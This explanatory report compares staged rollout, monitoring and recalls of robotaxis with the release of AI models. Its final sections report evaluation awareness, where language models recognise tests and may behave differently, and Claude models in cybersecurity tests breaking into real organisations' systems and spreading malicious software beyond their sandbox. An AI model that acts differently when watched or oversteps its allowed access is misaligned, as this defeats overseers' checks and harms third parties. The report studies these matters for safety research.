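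2. **Gradual rollout.** The software reaches part of the fleet first, city by city, on a schedule that Waymo writes beforehand. Extra monitoring checks whether the cars perform as predicted.
3. **A mileage cap.** The board sets the maximum distance the fleet may drive.
4. **The split between cities.** Two cities may both have rain within the permitted range, but one may have far more of it. The board can give more miles to the city where it is surer of the software.

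### What a clean stage is worth

Suppose cars with a new capability have driven 5 million miles without a serious event. The zero-failure bound then puts the event rate below 3 / 5 million, or 0.6 per million miles, at 95% confidence. At that upper limit, the next million miles would bring 0.6 events on average, and the chance of at least one would be 1 − e^(−0.6), or 45%.

If a company kept every stage to the same limit of 0.6 expected events, each stage could be a fifth as long as all the driving before it. The first would be 1 million miles, the second 1.2 million and the third 1.44 million. Getting from 5 million miles to the 275 million needed to compare death rates would take 22 stages, and a single event would interrupt the sequence.

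Short stages are much better at exposing common failures than rare ones. Waymo's fleet drives about 4 million miles a week, so a new version running on 5% of the cars would cover about 200,000 miles in a week. If that version had serious crashes at the human rate of 0.21 per million miles, about 20 times Waymo's own rate, there would still be a 96% chance of it having none that week. A fault that makes a car stop in traffic once every 1,000 miles would show up about 200 times.

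### Bootstrapping confidence

Engineers call this process bootstrapping, because a little safe driving justifies more driving, which supplies more evidence. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) worked out how much confidence bootstrapping can support. Their method starts with P, the probability before any driving that the system has no fault that could ever cause a mishap. It makes no other assumption about how bad the faults might be, and takes the worst case.

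Suppose P is 90%, so there is a 10% chance that the cars are faulty, and they have driven a million miles without a mishap. The worst case for the next five million miles is a car that has a mishap about every 2.7 million miles, since a much more dangerous car would probably have crashed already. Such a car has a 69% chance of driving the first million miles without a mishap, but only a 16% chance of driving the next five million without one. The clean first million lowers the probability that the car is faulty from 10% to about 7%. The chance of a mishap in the next five million miles is then 7% × 84%, or about 6%, which leaves 94% confidence that there won't be one.

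In general, if k is the ratio of future to past driving, and x is the chance that a faulty car would have a clean record so far, the confidence is

[P + (1 − P)x^(1+k)] / [P + (1 − P)x],

with x set to whatever value makes the result lowest. The table gives the P that a developer needs at the start, according to Bishop and colleagues.

| Future driving as a multiple of past driving | P needed for 90% confidence | For 95% | For 99% |
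|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| 1 | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 5 | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 100 | 89% | 95% | 99% |

The first row matches the earlier example of 5 million miles followed by another million. A developer who thought there was a 50% chance that the system had a dangerous fault could have 95% confidence in that next million. In the last row, P is almost the same as the confidence the developer wants, so the driving has added almost no confidence.

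A growing fleet uses up this allowance faster. With k = 5, a fleet of constant size that has a clean year can be trusted for another five. If the fleet starts from nothing and grows steadily, its total mileage increases with the square of time, so a clean year supports only about 17 more months. Bishop and colleagues also simulate a fleet of 5 vehicles that runs for two years and then gains 10 vehicles a month. The period covered by 95% confidence drops to 10 months when the growth begins. If the company adds only 3 vehicles a month for the first year, the period never falls below 15.4 months.

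The calculation assumes that the software and its use stay the same, and that future driving has the same mix of situations as past driving. A safety record from summer driving, for example, is a poor guide to winter driving. The calculation also assumes that mishaps are independent, and it applies only if there have been none, since one mishap proves that the system isn't fault-free.

Hardly anyone could justify a high P for a learned system in city traffic. Bishop and colleagues think a high P is plausible for a simple safety monitor on a vehicle in a mine or factory. For ordinary traffic, they replace "no faults" with "a very low mishap rate", but the method then works only for an early period. Updates are a further problem. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes extensions that carry evidence over from an older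 version by assuming the change was an improvement.

A small doubt about the starting assumption can greatly increase the estimated risk. Strigini (2025) gives the example of someone who is 90% sure that the chance of a mishap per mission is one in 10 million, but thinks that otherwise it could be one in 100. The overall chance is then about one in 1,000, almost entirely because of the 10% doubt.

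### Koopman's objection

Koopman rejects this way of establishing safety. In his 2022 talk *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance*, he argued that bootstrapping from accident-free miles exposes other road users to undue risk, even when the developer initially believes the system is probably perfect. He sees the same problem in the phased deployments that companies use to justify software updates. A small first stage exposes fewer people to a bad version but doesn't reduce the danger to each of them.

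The mathematics partly supports Koopman. If P is zero, the worst-case confidence is also zero, however many clean miles the cars have driven. Bishop and colleagues would agree that the developer needs good evidence before the first stage, and they claim confidence only for a limited period. They and Koopman disagree about whether anyone can justify the starting probability for a complex learned system, and on that point Koopman has the better case.

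He would instead bootstrap on the safety case, using each stage to test the developer's reasons for believing the car safe. Suppose a safety case claims that the car recognises closed freeway ramps. If even one car drives past a closure sign, that is evidence against the claim, even if the car hits nobody, so the developer can stop the expansion without waiting for a crash.

### Freeways in 2026

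Waymo added freeways in stages. Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* recounts that its cars first drove on them with safety drivers, then carried employees without a driver in Phoenix from 2024. In November 2025 the company opened freeway rides to the public in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area, and later added Austin and Miami. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that Pierre Kreitmann, a Waymo engineering director, mentioned before the launch that construction and police activity can be different on freeways.

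The first part of the table comes from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo's filing for the June recall. The autumn incidents come from the November filing, as reported by Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

| Date in 2026 | Incidents | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six entries into planned construction zones in Phoenix, past ramp-closure signs | Freeway restrictions until Waymo improves how it handles closures |
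| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the Bay Area | New freeway restrictions; on 8 June the Safety Board decides on a recall of 3,871 cars |
| 16 to 29 June | | Software update; freeway driving resumes from 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight closed-lane incidents | |
| 9 November | Three more | California bans driverless freeway operation on 11 November; Waymo suspends it everywhere |
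| 19 November | | Recall of 4,488 cars; the interim remedy is to remove freeway driving |

The April measures included better awareness of closures, but the May incidents had a partly different cause. The software had prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards over staying out of the construction zone, or had failed to recognise the zone. Waymo addressed both problems in the June update and made the cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone.

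About 14 weeks passed between the return to freeways and the first incident in the November filing. If those weeks were free of incidents, the formal method with k = 5 would have extrapolated from them to another 70 weeks without incidents for a fleet of constant size. Instead, Waymo had 11 incidents in under six weeks, so the method's assumptions didn't hold. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) reports that the company had expanded its California service area in August, so the mix of roads had probably changed. The incidents also weren't independent. Three cars entered the same construction zone on 5 November, which is to be expected when cars run the same software and encounter the same conditions.

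None of the closed-lane incidents in the autumn caused a collision or injury, and an analysis in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling. Judged by crashes, the expansion was going well, but in May a car sped through a construction zone with police behind it, and the couple inside told CBS News that they had expected to die (*Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). A safety case that claimed the cars could recognise closed ramps would have failed in April. Koopman, in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, counts the construction zones as the third problem that Waymo had tried to fix too quickly.

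Staging did limit the consequences, because Waymo could take its whole fleet off freeways and keep serving city streets. The decision to pull back was the weaker part. The company restricted freeway driving soon after the April and May incidents, but in November its cars were still entering closed lanes four days after three of them had driven into the construction zone. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the nationwide suspension began on the same day as the state's ban.

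Waymo also has a strong commercial reason to return to freeways. Koopman told the New York Times that robotaxis need highways to serve airports, which he called a huge fraction of the value they can unlock, according to WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026). This is a good reason to let a public authority control the stages. *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework*, from San Francisco's transport authority (SFCTA), proposes staged permits that would let a regulator send an operator back to an earlier stage. California's ban has much the same effect. To get it lifted, Waymo has to show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, as CBS News reports.

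### Floods and hand signals

The flood recall shows how quickly a company can shrink its operating domain. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), on 20 April, the day of the San Antonio incident, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to exclude more of the conditions in which a car might meet a flooded high-speed road. It was still working on a permanent fix when it filed the report in May. The restriction depended on predicting where water would collect. CBS News reports that Waymo paused service in Texas and Georgia in May because cars were entering flooded streets.

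Some hazards are almost impossible to exclude this way. On the day of the closed-lane recall, Waymo filed a second recall for the same 4,488 cars, over how they respond to police hand signals. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) describes the crash behind it, which happened on 8 May. An officer signalled a car to stop and it did, but passing traffic then hid the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that had come out from behind an obstruction. Waymo began sending out an update in mid-September and finished on 6 November. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* gives the same completion date.

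Waymo can remove freeways from its map, but an officer may start directing traffic at any junction without notice. To avoid that situation entirely, Waymo would have had to stop the whole service. Otherwise, it had to accept the risk until the update was ready. A company that expands in stages therefore needs to know which new conditions it could later exclude.

### Staged release of AI

OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in stages in 2019. It published a small version in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. It looked for misuse between releases and reported no strong evidence of any. That finding was useful evidence about the smaller versions but weaker evidence about the full model, which wrote more convincing text.

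Developers now usually expand access to a single model in stages, and they can use equivalents of all four of Waymo's controls. A developer can choose which tools the model may use, release it to a small share of users, cap the number of messages, and vary access by country or type of customer. An agent might first get permission to read a company's files, then to propose changes, and only later to make them.

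The main difference is how fast use grows. Suppose a service has 100 million conversations a day and gives a new model to 1% of its users. After five days, the new model has had 5 million conversations. If nobody has found a serious harm, the limit is again 0.6 per million, which would allow up to 60 harms a day at full release. Five days of full release would also involve 100 times as many conversations as the trial. This case matches the last row of the table, where the trial barely changes what the developer believed beforehand.

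More steps would help only if the harms become visible before the next step. OpenAI rolled out the sycophantic version of GPT-4o over two days in April 2025 and took another two to conclude that something was wrong, by which time everyone had it. Even a much slower rollout would finish before harm that builds up over months of conversation became visible.

Anthropic is delaying access as well as limiting it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, the work of making models more powerful. Amodei suggests that the law should require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before developers use a much stronger model to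 help build the next one.

Waiting gives the company time to run tests and watch the model in other work, but it produces no evidence by itself. Suppose staff monitor 10,000 sessions during the 14 days and find no sabotage. The upper limit on the rate of sabotage is then 3 in 10,000, so another 100,000 research sessions could include up to 30 cases. The experiment would be closer to one of Waymo's stages if Anthropic decided in advance which findings would extend the wait.

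### Jumps between versions

The method for carrying evidence across updates assumes that the new version is at least as safe as the old one. This is often reasonable for a car. But if the safety case for a general-purpose model relies on the model's inability to do something dangerous, a more capable version can completely invalidate that evidence.

A record of failed attacks by one version of a model can be almost useless for predicting how the next version will do. The UK AI Security Institute reported a clear example in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026). OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never managed to compromise this range, a simulated computer network for practising attacks, but the two newer models did so in every completed run. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and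 a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, so the results don't show how they would do against a defended company.

Part of the jump may come from how people measure success. Suppose a model must complete all 20 steps of an attack. If it succeeds at each step 70% of the time, it completes the attack less than once in 1,000 attempts. At 98% per step, it completes the attack in two thirds of attempts. A developer that tracks the individual steps could anticipate the jump, although it would still have to test each new version before giving anyone access.

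That includes its own staff. Waymo's employee rides were a cautious stage, with familiar passengers in one city. But inside an AI company, the first users may give the model more power than any customer will, such as access to the code and computers that the company uses to train its next model. A careful public rollout doesn't prevent harm from this internal use. Anthropic's 14-day wait addresses one internal use, and companies could apply the same four controls to the others by starting with few staff, few permissions and a cap on sessions.

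A developer cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them. Waymo could change the operating limits of its whole fleet on the day of the flood because it owns all the cars. A developer cannot control copies of a model on other people's computers, and the people who hold them can ignore its updates. The developer can first offer the model through its own service, but that trial shows only how people use it with filters and account checks in place. Once the weights are public, people can run the model without those safeguards, and an attacker can keep using a version that the developer wants to withdraw.

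## Monitoring, incident reports and recalls

If a driverless taxi runs over a hose at a fire and stops in front of the fire engine, its operator has to find out, judge how serious the incident is, and keep its other cars away from fires until engineers understand the mistake. It may also have to report the incident to the authorities. Then it has to change the software and check that the change worked. In July 2026 NHTSA wrote to developers about a pattern of similar incidents. According to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026), the agency complained of driverless cars that drove into emergency scenes, blocked ambulances or failed to respond to flares and smoke.

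### Detection and triage

Operators look first at data from their cars. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), which sets out the method behind BMW's Level 3 system, gives the example of a team that works around the clock to analyse every minimal risk manoeuvre in the customer fleet. This analysis catches cases in which the software detected a problem and stopped the car. It would miss a case in which a car drove over a fire hose because the software had classified the hose as flat debris, so operators also need reports from firefighters, passengers and remote staff.

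A more sensitive alarm finds more incidents, but more people are needed to review its alerts. If a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and the alarm goes off once every 1,000 miles, staff have 4,000 alerts to review each week. At five minutes each, that is full-time work for eight or nine people, while an alert every 100 miles would require more than 80.

Near misses could give earlier warning than crashes. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission tested two indicators of crash risk on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The better one was based on the distance to the vehicle ahead. When comparing a random crash with a random stretch of normal driving, it gave the crash the higher risk score 88.3% of the time. But even a good indicator can produce many false alarms, because dangerous moments are rare. If one moment in 10,000 is dangerous, an alarm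 that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest gives about 110 false alarms for every real one.

Once staff confirm a serious incident, the operator can restrict the fleet before anyone knows the cause, as Waymo did when it restricted freeway driving. In the fire hose case, the operator could route cars around every address where the fire service has sent an engine.

### What US operators must report

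NHTSA has required crash reports since 2021 under a standing general order. The current version, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), runs until April 2028. It applies to crashes on public roads if the ADS was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended, so it still covers crashes where the system handed over control just before impact.

| Result of the crash | Deadline for the report |
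|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, a vehicle towed away, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user struck | Five days after the company has notice |
| Property damage likely to exceed $1,000 | The 15th of the following month |
| Less damage, if the driverless car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | The 15th of the following month |

The definitions are broad. A car counts as involved if someone alleges that its braking made two other vehicles collide. A company has notice as soon as it receives an allegation, even an unverified one from a news report, so it can't delay the deadline by not investigating.

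Under NHTSA's crash-reporting order, an operator must submit a monthly report if its self-driving car bursts a fire hose. The operator doesn't have to report a car that only blocks a fire engine, even if someone dies because of the delay, because there is no crash. Cars that pass stopped school buses or enter closed lanes without hitting anything are also exempt from reporting. NHTSA can still investigate such incidents, but it has to learn about them some other way.

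In June 2025, NHTSA extended the deadline for reporting the worst crashes from one day to five. Its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that the agency often didn't follow up for several days anyway, and that most companies contacted it directly after a notable crash. Five days therefore seems reasonable, though it relies on companies volunteering urgent news sooner.

The reports help find defects but are a poor way to compare companies or years. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) counts 537 incidents with automated driving systems in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, mostly property damage. Fleets grew over that time, and halfway through 2025 NHTSA stopped requiring reports of some minor crashes. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) makes the general point that a raw count depends on how much and where a system drives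 as well as how it behaves.

Better monitoring can also make a company look worse, because the company reports more of its crashes. In late 2024 Tesla accounted for 40 of the 45 fatal crashes reported under the order, according to Engadget's *Trump’s team reportedly wants to end NHTSA reporting requirement for car crashes*. Most of its cars had driver assistance rather than an ADS. Tesla also had more of these cars than its rivals and collected more crash data from them in real time.

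### Reports under Regulation 185

UN Regulation 185 will make monitoring a continuing duty for manufacturers if it takes effect in January. They will have to report "critical" and "significant" occurrences, and cars must carry a recorder for safety-relevant data, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Draft guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* also makes performance problems within the ODD reportable if they present an unreasonable risk, even without a crash. The blocked fire engine fits this description much better than it fits the reporting criteria in the American order.

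The draft's reporting criteria are vague. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objected that the injury threshold, "medical attention", could include someone who gets a bandage at a pharmacy. It also objected to counting every crash in which a car has to be towed, because minor sensor damage can disable a driverless car. The alliance would prefer the thresholds in the American order, but that order also counts tow-aways for driverless cars. Britain has complained that the definition of a critical occurrence is logically inconsistent. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in October the European Commission proposed measurable criteria and a recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet.

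### Recalling a fleet with one owner

An American manufacturer that decides its vehicles have a safety defect has five working days to tell NHTSA. It must then notify the owners and fix the defect free of charge. With private cars this takes months, and many owners never bring the car in.

A robotaxi company owns all its cars and can update them remotely, so it can finish the repair before it files the recall, as Waymo did with its school bus defect. No cars have to be brought in, but the filing still puts the defect on public record and makes the company legally responsible for the remedy. NHTSA doesn't approve the fix beforehand, but it can open a new inquiry if incidents continue and order a recall if the company refuses to start one.

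Checking that the fix works can take longer than installing it. Suppose cars ran over hoses about once a month before the update. Even if the update did nothing, there would be a 37% chance of a month without an incident. Engineers would need three months without an incident to bring that chance down to 5%. They can get an answer sooner by replaying the original incidents, but that only tests situations similar to those incidents.

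### Cruise, October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then classified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over with the woman underneath it. It dragged her about 20 feet, at up to roughly 7 mph, before stopping again. She survived with severe injuries, and the human driver fled.

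Cruise staff met several authorities the next day. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, later found that more than 100 employees already knew about the dragging. The staff in the meetings didn't mention it. They meant to play the full video and let the officials see for themselves, but poor internet connections interrupted it in several meetings. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it saw only the footage up to the first stop and learned of the rest from another agency. Cruise said it had shown everything. The department received the full video on 13 October.

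The written record is less ambiguous, because Cruise left the dragging out of both reports it filed under NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023). The order, in force at the time, required a report within one day and an update within ten days.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24 October 2023 | The Department of Motor Vehicles suspends Cruise's driverless permits, citing both safety and misrepresentation |
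| 26 October 2023 | Cruise stops driverless operation across the country |
| November 2023 | Cruise recalls 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision; its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigns |
| June 2024 | The California Public Utilities Commission approves a penalty of $112,500 |
| September 2024 | Cruise agrees to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and accept closer supervision |
| November 2024 | Cruise admits filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and pays a $500,000 criminal fine |
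| December 2024 | General Motors, its owner, ends the robotaxi programme |

Engineers had a fix within about five weeks. Cruise estimated that without it, a similar crash could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week would have such a crash anywhere from every few weeks to twice a year. Hardly any test programme would find a failure that rare, so reports after release have to be complete.

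Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, and didn't conclude that the staff in the meetings had set out to deceive. Their intent made little difference to the regulators, who had no footage of their own and could judge the danger only from what Cruise gave them. Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more than the three penalties, which came to about $2.1 million. General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on the company. It gave cost and competition as its reasons for closing the service, so the crash and its aftermath may be only part of the explanation.

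### AI incident reports

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The law lists four kinds of incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury
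- a catastrophic risk materialises, meaning roughly that the model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in certain ways such as a weapon or a cyberattack
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk

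New York's RAISE Act follows California's law closely but shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The fine for a first violation is up to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue.

| | US standing order | UN Regulation 185 | California and New York AI laws |
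|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | A crash, down to minor property damage | Crashes above set thresholds, and other unreasonable risks | Death, injury or catastrophe of the listed kinds, or dangerous deception by a model |
| What data are kept | The company reports what data it has | A recorder in each car | No prescribed record of what the model did |
| Who can investigate | NHTSA; the NTSB can study causes | The approval authority | State officials, mainly to enforce the law |
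| Who can order withdrawal | NHTSA can order a recall; California can suspend permits | The approval authority can withdraw approval | Nobody, under these laws |

NHTSA's July exemption for Zoox's robotaxi expands federal power over driverless cars in one respect. It lets the agency set and update the conditions under which the robotaxis operate, according to Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026). The closest equivalent for AI is the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model.

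The American AI laws require incident reports only above a level of harm that most car incidents don't reach. The sycophantic GPT-4o probably wouldn't have met any of California's four conditions, and neither would the break-ins by Anthropic's models during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts anyway, with more detail than a crash report usually contains. But companies choose which incidents to disclose voluntarily, and outsiders can't tell how many they leave out.

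A short deadline wouldn't solve the lack of candour that Cruise exposed. The Department of Motor Vehicles had the full video 11 days after the crash, which is within the 15 days that California's SB 53 allows for reporting AI incidents. SB 53 does address candour in other ways, by prohibiting materially false statements about catastrophic risk and protecting employees who work on such risks if they report a danger. The protection for employees may matter more, because more than 100 people at Cruise could have told a regulator about the dragging.

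### Why a crash is easier to define

The 30-second rule works because a crash happens at a definite time and place and involves physical contact. A similar rule for chatbots would need to link a conversation to harm that may come weeks later. Suppose the law required a report whenever a user died within a month of a conversation. A service with 100 million users, of whom one in 200 dies each year, would file about 40,000 reports a month, nearly all for deaths unrelated to the chatbot. Limiting the rule to deaths the chatbot caused would make the number manageable, but the developer would then have to determine the cause before it knew whether to report. The standing order avoids this problem by requiring a report before fault is determined.

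Agents are more like cars here, because they change things that somebody can inspect. A law could require a report within five days whenever an agent enters or alters a computer system without its owner's permission, and a monthly report when an agent destroys data worth more than $1,000. Many of the reported incidents would turn out to be trivial, as they do under the standing order. The reports would also let regulators count incidents before the first catastrophe.

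### Hosted models and centrally updated fleets

A developer that runs a model on its own servers has the same kind of control as a robotaxi company. It can see failures across all its users, restrict a feature for everyone at once and replace a bad version without asking anyone to install anything. OpenAI took about a day to return ChatGPT to the earlier version of GPT-4o. As with robotaxis, a bad update also reaches everyone, and the company that holds the evidence has the most to lose from it.

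That evidence may not last, because some business customers arrange for the developer to keep no copies of their conversations, and users can delete theirs. This protects privacy but may leave investigators nothing to replay. One compromise is to save the relevant records only when an alarm goes off, much as a car's crash recorder does, but that works only for harms the alarm can detect.

Withdrawing a general-purpose model can also do more damage than withdrawing a self-driving taxi. If Waymo takes its cars off the freeway, passengers can ride with someone else. A hospital or bank that has built its software around one version of a model may find that the replacement behaves differently in ways it hasn't tested. Developers could reduce this problem by keeping the previous version ready to run, as long as it doesn't have the same fault.

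## Test awareness, adversaries and catastrophic harm

Every step from scenario tests to staged release depends on the software not behaving differently because somebody is testing it. Car developers rarely have to defend this assumption, but it failed for Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected laboratory emissions tests and cut pollution only then. Engineers had written that code deliberately, and measurements on the road exposed it. A language model, however, can learn to tell tests from real use without anyone intending it to.

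This ability is called evaluation awareness, and researchers measure it in three ways:

| Method | What researchers measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stated suspicion | How often the model writes that it may be in a test | A model can recognise a test without writing so |
| Prompted classification | How well the model sorts transcripts into tests and real use when asked | The model might never consider the question unprompted |
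| Internal probe | Whether a simple classifier can separate tests from real use using the model's internal activations | The classifier may respond to the format of the text |

### How well models recognise tests

The UK AI Security Institute used the first two methods in April 2026. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models work as research assistants in a simulated AI company, with opportunities to sabotage safety research. They built the simulation on Petri and copied the tools of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to make it realistic. They found no sabotage.

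With reasoning switched on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 36.3% of cases, and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but the institute couldn't see GPT-5's reasoning, so this is little evidence that GPT-5 didn't suspect a test.

For the second method, the models compared transcripts of the institute's real coding work with simulations of similar tasks. The best model picked out the simulation 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The sabotage tests were much easier to recognise, often because the tasks were so sensitive. Better simulation can remove suspicion caused by unrealistic surroundings, but not suspicion caused by an unusual task. Souly and colleagues point out that a test is still representative if the same task would raise the same suspicion in real use. This holds for everyday coding, but many of the most dangerous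 tasks hardly occur in real use yet.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, September 2026) had 12 models classify 746 transcripts as tests or real use. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript of real use, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of three companies did better than its predecessors.

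They also found a flaw in earlier measurements. Every model rated transcripts written by Claude models as more like real use, and the writer's identity explained 11% of the variation in scores. The effect persisted when they replaced up to nine of the last messages. This adds to the doubt about whether a new model would take OpenAI's replayed conversations for real use, since an older model wrote all but the last reply.

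Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit, because a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. The limit holds only if the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested.

Internal probes don't depend on a model's honesty. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (August 2026) built probes for six open-weight models from 16 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair describing a real user and the other an evaluator. At each model's best layer, the probe scored above 0.7 on the same scale. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to an honesty benchmark showed no sign of suspicion. The probe was also a poor guide to which answers showed suspicion, with a correlation below 0.19. A low rate of stated suspicion is therefore weak evidence that a model can't recognise a test.

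Some probes may detect the format of a prompt rather than the model's awareness of being tested. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained a probe in the usual way, on benchmark questions and ordinary chats, then rewrote real users' requests in the style of a benchmark. The probe labelled 94.5% of them as tests. When the training examples separated format from purpose, the error fell to 7.2%. Devbunova tested only one model, with 8 billion parameters. Heidari and colleagues' matched prompts make their probes less vulnerable to this mistake, but they still tested the probes on telling benchmark questions from ordinary chats, so format could explain part of the result.

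### Does awareness change behaviour?

If a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, and recognises 90% of tests, then 1,000 tests without a failure provide only as much evidence as 100 tests it doesn't recognise. The upper bound on its rate of misbehaviour rises from 0.3% to 3%. The size of the correction depends on how often the model changes its behaviour when it detects a likely test, which is harder to measure than how often it detects one.

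In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) ran the open model Qwen3-32B 500 times on each of 55 harmful requests, chosen because they often prompted suspicion of a test. The model refused 34.7% of the time when its reasoning mentioned no test, 42.6% when it mentioned a possible test of its abilities, and 79.8% when it mentioned a possible safety test. Some of this gap probably comes from the requests themselves, since a blatantly harmful one may prompt both suspicion and refusal. Counting each request equally narrows the gap between the first and last figures from 45 percentage points to 35. The researchers also inserted sentences about testing into the model's reasoning, but the paper's descriptions of the effect's direction conflict, so this experiment doesn't establish whether suspicion of a test causes refusal.

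Li and colleagues cite experiments that provide better causal evidence. When researchers altered the internal activations linked to awareness, safety-relevant behaviour changed. Together with the refusal figures, these experiments make it hard to argue that awareness is harmless. It is still unclear how much awareness distorts a typical safety test.

The distortion could also make a model look worse than it is. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) told models that they were talking to real users, but the models still labelled between 15% and 55% of the conversations as tests. They argue that a model hiding bad aims should behave well whenever it suspects a test, so a model that misbehaves despite suspecting one may be performing for safety researchers. They acknowledge that this assumes a scheming model always acts on its suspicion.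 For a release decision, the direction of the bias matters more than the motive, because a developer can't correct a test score without knowing it.

Developers can make tests more realistic, replay real conversations, or suppress the model's internal signals of test awareness during a test. The results of suppression are hard to interpret. When Zhuang and Aranguri steered Qwen away from awareness, the proportions of the different kinds of suspicion changed, so a fall in total suspicion doesn't show that the kind linked to refusals fell as much.

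None of these remedies is good enough yet for rare, high-stakes behaviour. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 and warned that evaluation awareness may have weakened the alignment assessment. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model because its outputs too often expressed suspicion that it was being tested. That seems the right response. If a model identified a test as a test, a clean result should count as missing evidence in the safety case, and the developer should rely more on access limits and monitoring.

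### When the test does the harm

More realistic tests can also be more dangerous. Testing a car can kill someone, as Uber's testing did in Tempe, but a developer can begin on a closed track. The equivalent for an AI agent is a sealed computer environment, but in 2026 several environments that were supposed to be sealed turned out to have gaps.

In July, Anthropic searched 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models had to find a piece of secret information in a fictional network. The prompts didn't limit where the models could look and told them they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

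One model attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. Another, Claude Mythos 5, published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 real systems installed it. The third broke into an unrelated company's system and stopped after concluding that the company was real. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its task impossible and tried to abandon it, but the command to stop didn't work, and the model went on to break into outside systems.

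Anthropic at first considered the incidents more like operational failures than alignment failures. By September it had concluded that the models had also been biased in their reasoning about whether their surroundings were real, and reckless in pursuing the task. It based this conclusion partly on replaying the runs with altered evidence. Stronger hints that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

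Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked the company with the matching name, already recognised that the company was real. In replays it acted against the company's site 69% of the time, and a record showing that the business was long established barely changed that. A notice on the site saying that access was not permitted cut the figure to 23%, and an explicit instruction from the operator cut it to zero. Much of the problem was therefore that nobody had stated the boundary, as when a self-driving car's operational design domain has not been written down.

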